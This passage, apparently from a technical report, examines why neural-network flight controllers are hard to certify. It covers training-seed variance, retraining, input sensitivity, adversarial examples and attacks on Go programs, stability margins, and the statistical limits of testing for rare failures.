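| Combined | 1 | 93% | 0.56° | 0.84° |
| Combined | 2 | 94% | 0.47° | 0.84° |

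Every learned version succeeded more often than the conventional controller. The success rates barely differ between seeds, but the purely learned controllers' larger bank-angle errors are nearly twice as large with seed 1 as with seed 2. The table probably understates the variation, since Fabisch and colleagues had already picked the best saved version from each run. It also covers only three seeds. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compares results from 3 and 20 seeds and warns that using few seeds can understate variance. In a separate comparison, Fabisch and colleagues limited the network to scaling the conventional controller's gains by a factor between about a half and two. Results were then much more consistent across runs, but peak performance was somewhat lower.

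The random seed can also change which manoeuvre a controller learns. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robot controllers trained to insert a peg into a hole. Some learned to turn the peg by dropping and catching it. This worked in simulation but was prone to failure on the real robot, where the gripper's timing was less exact.

*Beyond Success Rates* (2026), which examines reinforcement learning from recorded data on simulated robot tasks, calls the variance between seeds small. Its average for each of the four tasks is between 0.0025 and 0.0043, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 5 to 7 percentage points in the success rate. That is small enough for comparing algorithms, which was the paper's purpose, but very large for a flight control function.

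Variation between training runs is hard to measure on physical hardware. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) tested learned controllers on a robot arm in blocks of ten attempts. When he tested the same network twice, the two blocks differed by two successes on average, so a gap of that size between networks trained from different seeds may be due to chance.

### Retraining makes a new item

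An authority can accept test evidence for one set of weights, but that evidence doesn't cover the training recipe, which could have produced many others. Even if a manufacturer trained twenty networks with the same recipe and all of them passed, the recipe could still produce a failing network up to 14% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The contrast with conventional software is clearest when somebody makes a small change. To increase the height-holding program's tolerance from two metres to three, a programmer edits a constant, and traceability shows which requirement and tests depend on it. Test results for unrelated functions remain valid once engineers show that the edit cannot affect those functions, for instance through shared memory or timing. Recompiling unchanged code with the same compiler and settings normally produces the same program. A newer compiler may alter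 the machine code and require new tests, but the source code and requirements still define what the program should do.

To modify a learned controller, engineers change the training examples or the reward and train again. Retraining may change every weight, including weights that affect the controller's behavior in situations the engineers didn't mean to change. The requirements, test cases and simulator remain useful, but the old results apply to a network the aircraft no longer uses, so the tests have to be repeated. Jahn and Siebert repeat the full validation even without retraining, when they convert a trained passenger counter to low-precision arithmetic, because they treat the result as an unrelated network.

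### Keeping the recipe under control

Manufacturers can at least keep track of which network they have and how they obtained it. The simplest step is to archive the weights, since a copied file is identical to the original even if nobody can repeat the training. They then use configuration control to record everything that went into the run, including the seeds, the data and their labels, the simulator, the exact software versions and the type of GPU.

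The implementation can matter as much as the algorithm. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of the same reinforcement learning method on the same simulated robot, with networks of the same shape. The average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205.

A complete archive lets an investigator rebuild the network after an accident and check that the manufacturer trained it on the declared data. However, it doesn't correct faults in the network. With such an archive, each of the five seeds in the quadrotor study would reproduce its own controller every time, including the one with the worst score, and the robot that drops its peg would learn to drop it again if retrained.

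### Choosing among runs

If some runs are better than others, engineers can train several networks and keep the best. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* recommends adding random errors to each controller's commands in simulation and choosing the controller that still succeeds most often. Ranking controllers this way agreed well with their performance on the real robot, presumably because a strategy that depends on exact timing fails once the commands are noisy.

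Choosing the best of several trained networks also inflates its score. If twenty networks each succeed on exactly 90% of flights in the long run, and each gets 100 test flights, luck alone will spread their scores, and the best will typically get about 95. A manufacturer that reports this figure is claiming half the true failure rate for a network that is no better than the other nineteen. *Let's Play Again* (2019) identifies this as the multiple comparisons problem and warns that researchers can fall into it unknowingly. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several known codebases included a search for the best seed.

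Researchers who claim that an algorithm is good mislead readers if they report only its best runs. But a manufacturer makes a claim about one trained network, so it may choose that network however it likes, provided that the evidence for certification comes from tests it didn't use to make the choice.

### Combining networks and comparing versions

An ensemble runs several separately trained networks and averages their outputs, so that the differences between them partly cancel. Summers and Dinneen found that two single networks disagreed on 10.7% of images, two ensembles of five networks on 4.1%, and two ensembles of twenty on 2.0%. Building each ensemble from five networks saved at intervals during a single training run takes less compute, and it reduced disagreement to 6.1%.

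All the members of the ensemble still have to run in operation, which multiplies the computing load on avionics hardware that is already short of capacity. Averaging can also be dangerous in control, as with a random policy, because the mean of two safe commands may be unsafe. It also doesn't remove an error that all the members share because the training data never covered the situation. Disagreement among the members can still serve as a warning. Pairs of the 50 classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained disagreed, on average, on about 25% of the standard test images of 113 kinds of object, and on about 51% of pictures that showed the same kinds of object in deliberately varied settings.

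When a manufacturer replaces a network, engineers can use regression tests to find what the update has broken. They run the old and new networks on the same cases and look for any that only the old one handles correctly. Comparing average scores would miss these failures. If two of Summers and Dinneen's classifiers had the same 90% accuracy, the new one could still fail on as many as one image in twenty that the old one got right. For a controller, engineers would have to replay whole flights, because a different command early on leads the two versions into different situations.

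## Why can a small change in the input change the command so much?

Even a frozen network with fixed arithmetic can give very different commands for two nearly identical sensor readings. Sensors rarely report exactly the same values on two flights, so this sensitivity affects every controller in service.

### Measuring sensitivity

Engineers measure input sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

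|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × |x − y|

for every pair of inputs x and y. In other words, the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. In the toy height-holding network, the constant is 0.15 degrees per metre for height and 0.6 degrees per metre per second for rate of climb. To get a single figure for several inputs, engineers must choose how to combine the changes into one distance, and the figure depends on that choice and on the units.

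For a large network, the exact constant is hard to calculate, so engineers often settle for an upper bound, which they get by multiplying the constants of the individual layers. ReLUs don't raise the bound because they never enlarge a change. If each of three layers can multiply a change by at most 3, the whole network can multiply it by at most 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. With ten such layers, the limit is 59,049. *Parseval Networks* (2017) points out that the constant can grow exponentially with depth.

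A network may never come close to this bound, because a change would have to hit the most sensitive direction at every layer. The toy network's two layers have gains of about 2.92 and 0.42, measured by straight-line distance. Their product is 1.24, but the network's true constant is 0.62. The product is larger because it allows for both hidden units responding at once, which never happens in this network. A large bound therefore doesn't show that a network is dangerous, although a small one does guarantee that it is insensitive. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, credits Szegedy and colleagues with the idea of checking robustness layer by layer, and notes that later work found the bound might be loose.

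### Adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) drew wide attention to adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered slightly, on purpose, to make a network give the wrong answer. In some of the paper's image collections, people could not tell the altered pictures from the originals. The problem is older than deep networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few changes to an email's text could get it past a simple linear spam filter.

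*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that a large number of inputs is enough to explain why a small change can have a large effect. For example, a unit might add up 1,000 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1. If every input shifts by 0.01 in the direction that raises the sum, each contributes 0.001 and the output moves by 1.0. If the shifts have random signs, most of them cancel and the output typically moves by about 0.03. With ten inputs, even the worst shift moves the output by only 0.01. An image network with hundreds of thousands of pixels is therefore much more exposed to this effect than a controller that reads a few dozen sensor values.

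That explanation depends on a network behaving almost linearly close to any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found significant nonlinearity even within small changes to the input, with more in the adversarial direction than in random ones. The arithmetic for the single unit is still correct, but it doesn't fully explain how a deep network behaves.

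An altered image that fools one network often fools others with different designs and training data. A manufacturer that compares the outputs of two separately trained networks therefore cannot assume they will fail on different images.

### Attack, noise and unfamiliar conditions

Most disturbances an aircraft meets are not attacks. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues from Mälardalen University and the Swedish aircraft maker Saab distinguish natural variation in the inputs from changes made to mislead the network.

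Sensor noise is small and affects every reading, but it has no particular direction, so much of it cancels out. Engineers can measure it and estimate how often it will cause an error of a given size. Fog or heavy snow changes many pixels by a large amount. A Lipschitz constant limits the change in output to a multiple of the change in input, so when the input changes this much, the limit is too loose to be much use. The weather may also hide the runway completely. Forsberg and colleagues expect a system meant for poor visibility to need several types of sensor.

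A network can also produce a wrong output from a clear image if the image shows something the training data did not cover. For example, it might classify a motorway as a runway with high confidence. Some designs add a monitor to detect unfamiliar inputs, as a later section explains.

To attack the network deliberately, someone must be able to influence its inputs. Gyroscopes inside an aircraft offer fewer opportunities for this than a camera pointed at the ground, and Forsberg and colleagues single out autonomous landing as an application where attacks matter. Because an attacker chooses the input, engineers have to consider the worst one the attacker could produce, and a low failure rate on randomly chosen tests gives little reassurance.

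### What the closed loop adds

Because each command affects the next input, one overreaction can lead to a larger one. Suppose a simplified controller corrects by k times the height error at each step. If k is 0.5, an error of 20 metres shrinks to 10 and then 5. If k is 1.5, the aircraft overshoots by 10 metres but still settles. If k is 2.5, the error goes from 20 metres low to 30 metres high and then 45 metres low. Every command pushes the aircraft in the right direction, but the oscillation grows because the controller reacts too strongly. A network whose output changes too sharply with its input in one small region can start such an oscillation there, even if it behaves well everywhere else.

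The near-ties described earlier are a further problem for controllers that choose between separate actions. The command jumps at the boundary between "turn left" and "turn right", even if the scores behind the choice change smoothly, so no finite Lipschitz constant can bound the change. Near the boundary, sensor noise can make the advice alternate between the two turns, and the aircraft may then fly almost straight towards the intruder. Engineers can require a new action to score higher than the current one by a set amount, but the controller will then be slower to change its advice when it should.

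Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured whether tiny changes grow or shrink in the loop. They trained controllers with three reinforcement learning methods on seven simulated tasks, started each simulation twice from almost the same state, and calculated how fast the two runs separated. On the three simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the runs converged with two of the methods. With the third, they drifted apart, but the scores stayed stable. On the four harder tasks, which involved a walking robot and a running one, the runs diverged exponentially with every method. In one case, changing the walker's torso angle by 0.0005 degrees clearly altered its motion after 50 steps and changed the total score.

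Neither the simulator nor the controller in that example used randomness. Repeating the run from exactly the same state would give the same result, but nobody could predict that result from a real sensor reading. This is probably one reason people call such controllers non-deterministic. The study compared neural networks only with a controller that did nothing, so it doesn't show that they cause the sensitivity. A conventional walking controller might be just as sensitive, and the result may not apply to an aircraft in steady flight, which has no feet hitting the ground. Young and Pugeault report that penalising this divergence during training reduced it.

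### Opponents that search for weaknesses

In a contest, an opponent controls part of the input. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained software opponents against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The opponents could make only legal moves, but they could practise against a frozen copy of KataGo as often as the researchers liked. One of them, trained with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, won over 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. Amateurs could easily beat that opponent. It won by steering KataGo into letting a large ring of its own stones be captured, a threat that human players readily see.

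KataGo also looks ahead before each move, but the opponent won 72% of games even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The same strategy worked against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. First, they trained KataGo on positions from the known attack, and it never lost to the original opponent again. But when they trained that opponent further, using 8% as much computing as the defence, it won 92% of games. Second, they alternated between improving the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. A new opponent trained with less than 5% of the final defender's computing still beat it in 81% of games at a moderate search setting. Third, they replaced KataGo's network with one of a different design, which lost to the same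 kind of attack.

KataGo failed in positions that were legal and clear but that it had rarely or never met the like of in training, so limiting its response to small changes would not necessarily have helped. This kind of failure matters more for an aircraft that fights than for one that only has to handle gusts, because an enemy pilot who knows the controller's weaknesses can exploit them. The enemy would normally need a copy of the controller, or a good imitation, to practise as freely as the Go opponents did.

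### Margins for error in classical control

Engineers use two standard measures, the gain margin and the phase margin, to state how much error a conventional control loop can tolerate. The gain margin is the factor by which the controller's response can grow before the loop becomes unstable. In the simplified height example, the loop settles as long as k is below 2, so a controller with k = 0.5 has a gain margin of 4. Delay reduces the margin. If each command depends on a reading that is one step old, the limit on k falls to 1 and the gain margin falls to 2. At k = 0.5, the loop can tolerate a delay of two steps but not three. The phase margin expresses this tolerance for delay as an angle, which is the extra lag the loop can take, measured as a fraction of a full cycle of oscillation.

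According to *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024), gain and phase margins are so well accepted in aviation that they form part of the FAA's regulations. But a loop with large gain and phase margins can still become unstable when the gain and the lag both change very slightly at once. The disk margin covers these simultaneous changes. For example, a symmetric disk margin of two-thirds guarantees stability if the gain is anywhere between half and twice its design value, and it also allows for some lag.

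A linear controller responds 100 times as strongly to a 100-metre error as to a 1-metre error, so when the aircraft's behaviour is also close to linear, one stability margin covers errors of every size. A ReLU network divides its input space into many regions, each with its own slope. Engineers can calculate a margin for one region, but it holds only while the aircraft stays there, and a gust may carry the aircraft through several regions in a second. Even margins for many regions would not prove that the control loop stays stable as the aircraft moves between them.

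Engineers can instead measure the margins by experiment. For a learned autopilot that was too nonlinear for the classical formulas, *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design* (2019) suggests finding the largest increase in gain and the longest delay that still leave the loop stable. The measured margins apply to the manoeuvres that engineers simulate, and a different manoeuvre may have a smaller margin.

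Junnarkar and colleagues instead enforce the margin during training. After each training step, their program checks whether it can prove that the controller has the required disk margin. If not, it replaces the controller with a similar one for which the proof succeeds. The method requires a linear model of the vehicle, although it can allow for some nonlinearity and error within stated bounds. It also excludes networks that add constants inside their layers, as the toy network does with its two −1 terms, because constants can shift the point where the vehicle settles. The researchers demonstrated the method in a simulation of a flexible rod on a cart.

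### Conventional software can be sensitive too

The toy network and the conventional program in the first section compute the same function, so they are equally sensitive. Ordinary software can be much more sensitive than either. A program that switches control laws at 200 knots may give quite different commands at 199 and 201. The ACAS Xu table also changes its advice at certain boundaries, and any network that copies the table accurately must do the same. Classical margins do not cover such jumps either. When a conventional controller changes its gains with speed and height, engineers check the margins at many flight conditions and rely on simulation and judgement for the conditions in between.

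*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of controller on a simulated aircraft weighing about 5 kilograms. The aircraft followed looping paths in wind while its aerodynamics differed from the designers' model. When these errors varied at random, the learned controller's average distance from the path was 2.29 metres, against 4.98 metres for a conventional controller that switched between control laws. When a second network chose the errors to cause as much trouble as possible, both averages rose by about 20%, to 2.77 and 5.96 metres. Marquis and colleagues warn that the results depend on their design choices, so a better-tuned conventional controller might have come closer to the learned one.

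Somebody chose the 200-knot threshold, so testers can try speeds on either side of it. The main difference with a network is that no specification lists the inputs at which its command changes abruptly.

### Training with disturbances

Engineers can make a controller less sensitive by training it under varied conditions. In domain randomisation, the simulator randomly varies the wind, sensor noise or aircraft's aerodynamics between flights. In adversarial training, a second program searches for the conditions or inputs that make the controller perform worst. Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training with adding random noise, using pictures of handwritten digits. Their ordinary network misread 89.4% of the adversarial examples. With random noise added to the training pictures, the error rate was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, while training on adversarial examples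 cut it to 17.9%. The improved network still assigned high confidence to its wrong answers.

Marquis and colleagues made a similar comparison in flight control. They compared four training methods and trained four networks with each, because results vary from run to run. They tested each network on 1,000 simulated flights.

| Aerodynamic errors in training | Training rounds | Average distance from path | Largest distance per flight, on average |
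|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
| Random | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Adversarial | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Adversarial | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

Adversarial training gave the best result after 500 rounds but the worst after 100, probably because the controller had not yet learned to fly while its opponent was also improving. The longer adversarial training helped most on the worst flights. Controllers trained this way rarely strayed more than 15 metres from the path, while the others occasionally strayed by as much as 25.

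The adversary in these tests had trained against a separate conventional controller. This made the comparison between the learned controllers fair, but it meant that none of them faced an opponent trained to exploit its particular weaknesses. The Go programs also did well against known opponents but lost to new ones.

Training for many conditions at once can make a controller too cautious, because flights with a jammed rudder may push the weights one way and normal flights the other. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Marquis and Farhood, 2026) addresses this with a second network that adjusts the first according to which control surface has jammed. In simulation, this design handled failures that changed during the flight better than a single network did, although training had included no such failures. The two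 networks together still form a frozen network, but the aircraft has to identify the fault correctly.

### Limiting the network's response

A more direct method is to limit the Lipschitz constant during training. Spectral normalisation scales down each layer's weights so that the layer cannot enlarge a change by more than a set factor. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) applies it to walking robots and reports that a quick approximation of each layer's gain is accurate enough. *TACO* (2025) limits every layer of a network that flies a drone through acrobatic manoeuvres, and its experiments include real flights. Its bound for the whole network multiplies the layer limits by the scaling of the inputs and outputs, because that scaling also enlarges or shrinks changes.

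A Lipschitz limit can help prove that the whole control loop is stable. *Neural-ESO* (2026) uses a network to predict disturbances, with a conventional estimator as its teacher. The stability proof requires that the prediction never change too fast, which the Lipschitz limit guarantees.

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) reports the criticism that limiting the Lipschitz constant may restrict a network too much, which would make it a less capable controller. Loose bounds on the constant make the restriction more severe. If engineers scaled down the toy network until the product of its layer gains was 0.62, its true constant would drop to about 0.31, and it would respond half as strongly as the limit was meant to allow. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) concludes that limiting the constant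 can make networks robust, but finds shortcomings in the methods for computing it. Verification tools can calculate tighter bounds around individual inputs, which the section on proof covers.

A weaker response can make a control loop less safe. The toy network's response to rate of climb slows the aircraft as it nears the target height, and halving only that response would make it overshoot more. A naturally unstable aircraft needs a controller that reacts strongly enough to hold it steady. A disk margin therefore sets a lower limit on the gain as well as an upper one.

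### Penalising jerky commands

Controllers trained by reinforcement learning often swing between extreme commands. Marquis and colleagues say this can wear out actuators and make the controllers work less well in practice than in simulation. They therefore reduce the reward at each step by a penalty proportional to the square of the change in the command. Because the change is squared, one ten-degree jump is penalized ten times as much as ten one-degree steps combined. A second penalty discourages commands close to the limits of the control surfaces.

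Penalizing quick movements makes commands smoother but less accurate, because the controller is slower to correct an error. Even with the penalty, the trained controller still made small, rapid oscillations. The penalty affects only what the network learns in simulation, so it cannot prevent a sudden command in a situation that training missed. Engineers who need a firm limit can put a rate limiter between the network and the control surface, but the limiter delays large corrections, which reduces the loop's stability margin.

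## Why can testing alone not show that a learned controller is safe enough?

Marquis and colleagues tested each of their learned controllers on 1,000 simulated flights. A test of that size can rank controllers, but it is far too small to show that one of them meets the target of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

### The rule of three

Suppose a controller has a fixed probability p of failing on each flight, and the flights are independent. The probability that it completes n flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers see no failures, they can reject any value of p that would have made such a clean record unlikely. At the usual 95% confidence level, "unlikely" means a probability below 5%, so the largest value of p they cannot reject satisfies

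(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a controller completes n test flights without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 flights without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or one flight in 333. If one of the flights fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 0.47% for 1,000 flights.

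To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. They can't shorten this by counting each command as a separate trial. The height-holding controller issues 180,000 commands an hour, but consecutive sensor readings are nearly identical, so those commands amount to far fewer than 180,000 independent tests.

Two papers from 1993 established this limit for software in general. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

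In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer who has no prior opinion about a system and then sees it run for some time without failure. For that observer, the chance that the system will run at least as long again without failing is 50%. A 50% chance of another billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. The target is not excessive, because by their estimate a system that meets it still has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

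Neither calculation depends on how the software works, so the limit applies equally to a neural network and to a conventional autopilot.

Simulation can supply the necessary test hours, since a thousand computers, each simulating flight a thousand times faster than real time, would complete three billion hours in 125 days. Butler and Finelli doubted that accelerated testing would help with flight control, partly because real-time systems tend to use their computers' full capacity and partly because someone has to decide whether each output is correct. Faster computers weaken the first objection for a small network, but the tests then no longer cover the avionics hardware. Even a test with no failures would only establish the failure rate in the simulator, whose model of gusts, sensor faults and aerodynamics may be wrong in the rare conditions that cause accidents.

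### How conventional software gets approved

Aviation authorities approve conventional software without this evidence. According to the DO-178 guidance, quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, it sets no numerical error rates for software because its writers examined methods of estimating them and trusted none enough for certification. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

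DO-178C calls for evidence about the design instead. A reviewer who reads the conventional height-holding program can see that one formula covers every value of d above 2, so tests of a few of those values can represent the rest.

Littlewood and Strigini were not satisfied with this. They calculated that if a development method has succeeded on all of n past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten would give only 92%. The safety record of certified aircraft software has been better than that figure might suggest. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) repeats a claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. The claim comes from a 2011 source, which predates the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In those crashes, the software met its requirements,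 but the requirements were dangerous.

Engineers have much less design evidence for a neural network because they cannot trace its weights to requirements. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* argues that formal methods are practical only for systems designed to suit them, and few training procedures aim for that. A manufacturer with a large network must therefore rely more on testing, even though testing cannot demonstrate the required failure rate.

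A majority vote among several networks can still be wrong if most of them fail together. Butler and Finelli calculated that if three programs each fail once in a million executions, and fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But they cited an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program, written by different programmers, on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Separately trained networks also share mistakes, and some altered images fool several of them. To prove that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to test the combined system for as long as a single network.

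### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run, which helps testers find untested parts of a conventional program. A network's code is mostly a loop that multiplies inputs by weights and adds the results, so a single test runs every line, whether the weights are good or bad. At level A, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome. This requirement adds little for a network, because the only decision is whether a weighted sum is positive, and all the ReLU units can share the line of code that checks it.

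A more demanding measure is which patterns of on (positive) and off (zero) units the tests cover, since each pattern gives the network a different linear formula. The toy height-holding network has two units and so four conceivable patterns. The two units can never be on at once, and the remaining three patterns match the three branches of the conventional program, so three tests can cover them all.

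A network with 300 units, the size of the networks used to compress the ACAS Xu table, has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of them cannot occur. With five inputs and all 300 units in one layer, geometry limits the number to about 20 billion. The number can be far higher when the units are spread over several layers, as they are in the ACAS Xu networks.

Neuron coverage is an alternative that takes less work. It measures the share of units that have been on in at least one test. For the toy network, two tests reach 100%: an aircraft in level flight 20 metres too low, and another 20 metres too high. If training had swapped the signs of the two output weights, the controller would push the nose down when the aircraft was low, but the same two tests would still give 100%. The network that ignores the rate of climb also scores 100%. Stricter versions divide each unit's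 output into ranges or count combinations of units, which requires more tests, but the score still doesn't depend on whether the commands are correct.

These coverage measures are more useful for finding tests than for judging safety. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* describes tools that generate artificial images to look for unexpected behaviour, and suggests using the results to decide where more training data is needed. Coverage can reveal gaps in the tests, but even high coverage is not evidence of a low failure rate.

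### When service differs from the tests

The rule of three applies to service only if the test flights have the same mix of conditions as flights in service. Suppose a controller always fails in gusts above a certain strength, which occur on one flight in 100,000 where the manufacturer tests it. The controller has a 90% chance of completing 10,000 test flights without a failure, and the resulting bound of 0.03% is correct for that region. If an airline then uses it in mountains where such gusts occur on one flight in 100, the failure rate will be 1%, or 33 times the bound.

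Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software, whose reliability can differ greatly between users. They knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another by measuring how demanding each environment is. The problem is worse for neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks produced by the same training process can perform equally well in familiar conditions but very differently in new ones.

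*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* asks applicants to list the conditions that the system will meet and the expected proportion of each. The final test data should cover that list and come from different flights than the training data, ideally collected by an independent party. This is hardest for the rare conditions that matter most. Recorded data are also less suited to testing a controller, because they show situations produced by somebody else's commands rather than its own.

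### Bounds from the training data

Statistical learning theory offers a guarantee that doesn't need a separate test. Suppose training picks one of N possible networks using n independent examples. With 95% confidence, the chosen network's true error rate exceeds its error rate on those examples by at most

√((ln N + 3) / 2n)

The term ln N allows for the possibility that training found a network that fits the examples by luck. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln N is about 22 million. With a million examples, the margin is 3.3, or 330 percentage points. No error rate can exceed 100%, so the bound is useless. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 110 billion examples.

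For the eight-weight toy network, a million training examples give a guaranteed margin of just under one percentage point, whereas a separate test on a million examples without an error would give a bound of 0.0003%. More refined bounds account for how training works or how simple the resulting network is. They still assume that conditions in service resemble those in training, and they can't get far below 1/n without further assumptions, because a network that fails on average once in n cases has a 37% chance of getting n examples right.

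### What 1,000 simulated recoveries support

A recent flight-control study shows how narrow the conclusion from a set of simulations can be. Sayyed and Sinha (2026), in *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, combined a learned controller with a conventional one that corrects the error when it grows too large. They ran 1,000 trials on a simulated F-18, choosing the starting airspeed, angle of attack, sideslip and rotation rates at random from wide ranges. The controller had to bring the aircraft to an angle of attack of 20 degrees. The final errors averaged −0.21 degrees and were mostly within half a degree, well inside a tolerance of two degrees.

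Sayyed and Sinha accurately call this an "empirical robustness check" over the tested starting conditions. They don't report how many tests failed. If none did, the rule of three supports the claim that this controller, with these weights and this target, fails in at most 0.3% of starting conditions drawn evenly from those ranges in this simulator. Real aircraft get into trouble more often at some speeds and angles than at others, so the 0.3% figure can't be used as a failure rate in service.

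The trials also did not vary the aircraft's aerodynamics or disturbances such as wind. Training had varied the mass, aerodynamics and wind, but that does not test how the trained controller handles them. All the results came from one training run, so they cannot show how a retrained controller would behave. The trials tested the learned and conventional parts together, so they give no failure rate for the network alone.

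### Searching for failures

Random testing wastes most simulations on easy flights. In adaptive stress testing, a search program instead chooses the disturbances in the simulator, such as gusts, sensor noise or another aircraft's manoeuvres. It earns a reward for causing a failure and loses reward for each unlikely disturbance it uses. Over many simulations, it learns to find the most probable sequence of events that leads to an accident. Engineers learn more from a failure caused by three moderate gusts in a row than from one that requires a hurricane.

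A program that searches for failures can expose in hours a fault that random flights might miss for centuries. But a search that finds nothing doesn't measure the failure rate, because it may have missed the conditions that cause failures. KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player, still had a weakness that only a different kind of opponent revealed.

### Making rare events common

Importance sampling, a form of rare-event simulation, can estimate a very low failure rate by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then correcting for the change. Suppose gust strength follows a normal distribution and the controller fails whenever a gust exceeds six standard deviations, which happens about once in a billion gusts. Ordinary simulation would need billions of gusts to measure that rate. If engineers instead draw gusts from a distribution centred on six standard deviations,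 half of them cause failures. The engineers then weight each failure by how much less likely its gust is under the original distribution. About 10,000 gusts are enough to estimate the rate to within 5%.

The method can therefore estimate failure rates as low as one in a billion, but the estimate depends heavily on the gust model. If real gusts vary by 10% more than the model assumes, the failure rate is about 25 times higher. Nobody has enough measurements of one-in-a-billion gusts to rule out an error of that size. Engineers also have to know roughly which conditions cause failures. If the network also fails in an unusual combination of light wind and low speed, samples concentrated on strong gusts may never include it.

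### Starting from what engineers already believe

Bayesian methods combine test results with prior belief, so engineers need a basis for that belief. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only what they can defend and assume the worst about everything else. Suppose they are 90% sure that a controller has no dangerous fault, and have no view on how often it would fail if it did have one. After t failure-free hours, the worst assumption is a failure rate of about 1/t, because a much higher rate would probably have caused a failure already and a much lower one would do less harm. The expected failure rate is then at most about 0.039/t.

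Getting this below one in a billion takes 39 million failure-free hours, or about 4,500 years. That is far fewer hours than the rule of three requires, though the two figures are not directly comparable because one is an average and the other a 95% limit. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would accumulate the hours in 13 years. But the authority would have to let them fly first, and retraining the network would restart the count.

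The 90% figure is also hard to justify. A proof might support it for a small network with a precise specification. But an image network known to misread some pictures cannot be free of faults, so engineers would have to defend a belief about its failure rate instead. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that the expensive analyses behind claims of extremely rare accidents are "so often wrong". Any prior belief based on such an analysis has to allow for the chance that the analysis is wrong.

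### A proposal for statistical certificates

Levy and Perl propose that regulators set a maximum failure probability and a range of disturbances, and that developers then show statistically that their network stays below that maximum. The developer makes many randomly disturbed copies of an input and records the network's highest score for a wrong answer on each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a transformation, the fitted curve gives the probability that the network will choose a wrong answer. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error.

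The method doesn't require access to the weights and works on networks too large for formal proof. Levy and Perl illustrate it with a car's emergency braking system and adopt aviation's failure rate figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Their case study describes the procedure but doesn't report a measured failure rate.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a number of samples proportional to one over the margin squared. A margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. A computer that processed a million images a second would need 73,000 years. The published test in *gRoMA* (2023) used 100 images per category from a standard collection. For a sample of that size, the same inequality gives a margin of about 12 percentage points at 95% confidence.

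Fitting a curve requires fewer samples because it extrapolates from them. A thousand scores show the shape of the distribution out to about three standard deviations, but a one-in-a-billion event lies at six. Levy and Perl report that the estimates were within 1% of exact calculations on small ACAS Xu networks. That is good agreement for ordinary failure rates, but an error of one percentage point is ten million times larger than 10⁻⁹.

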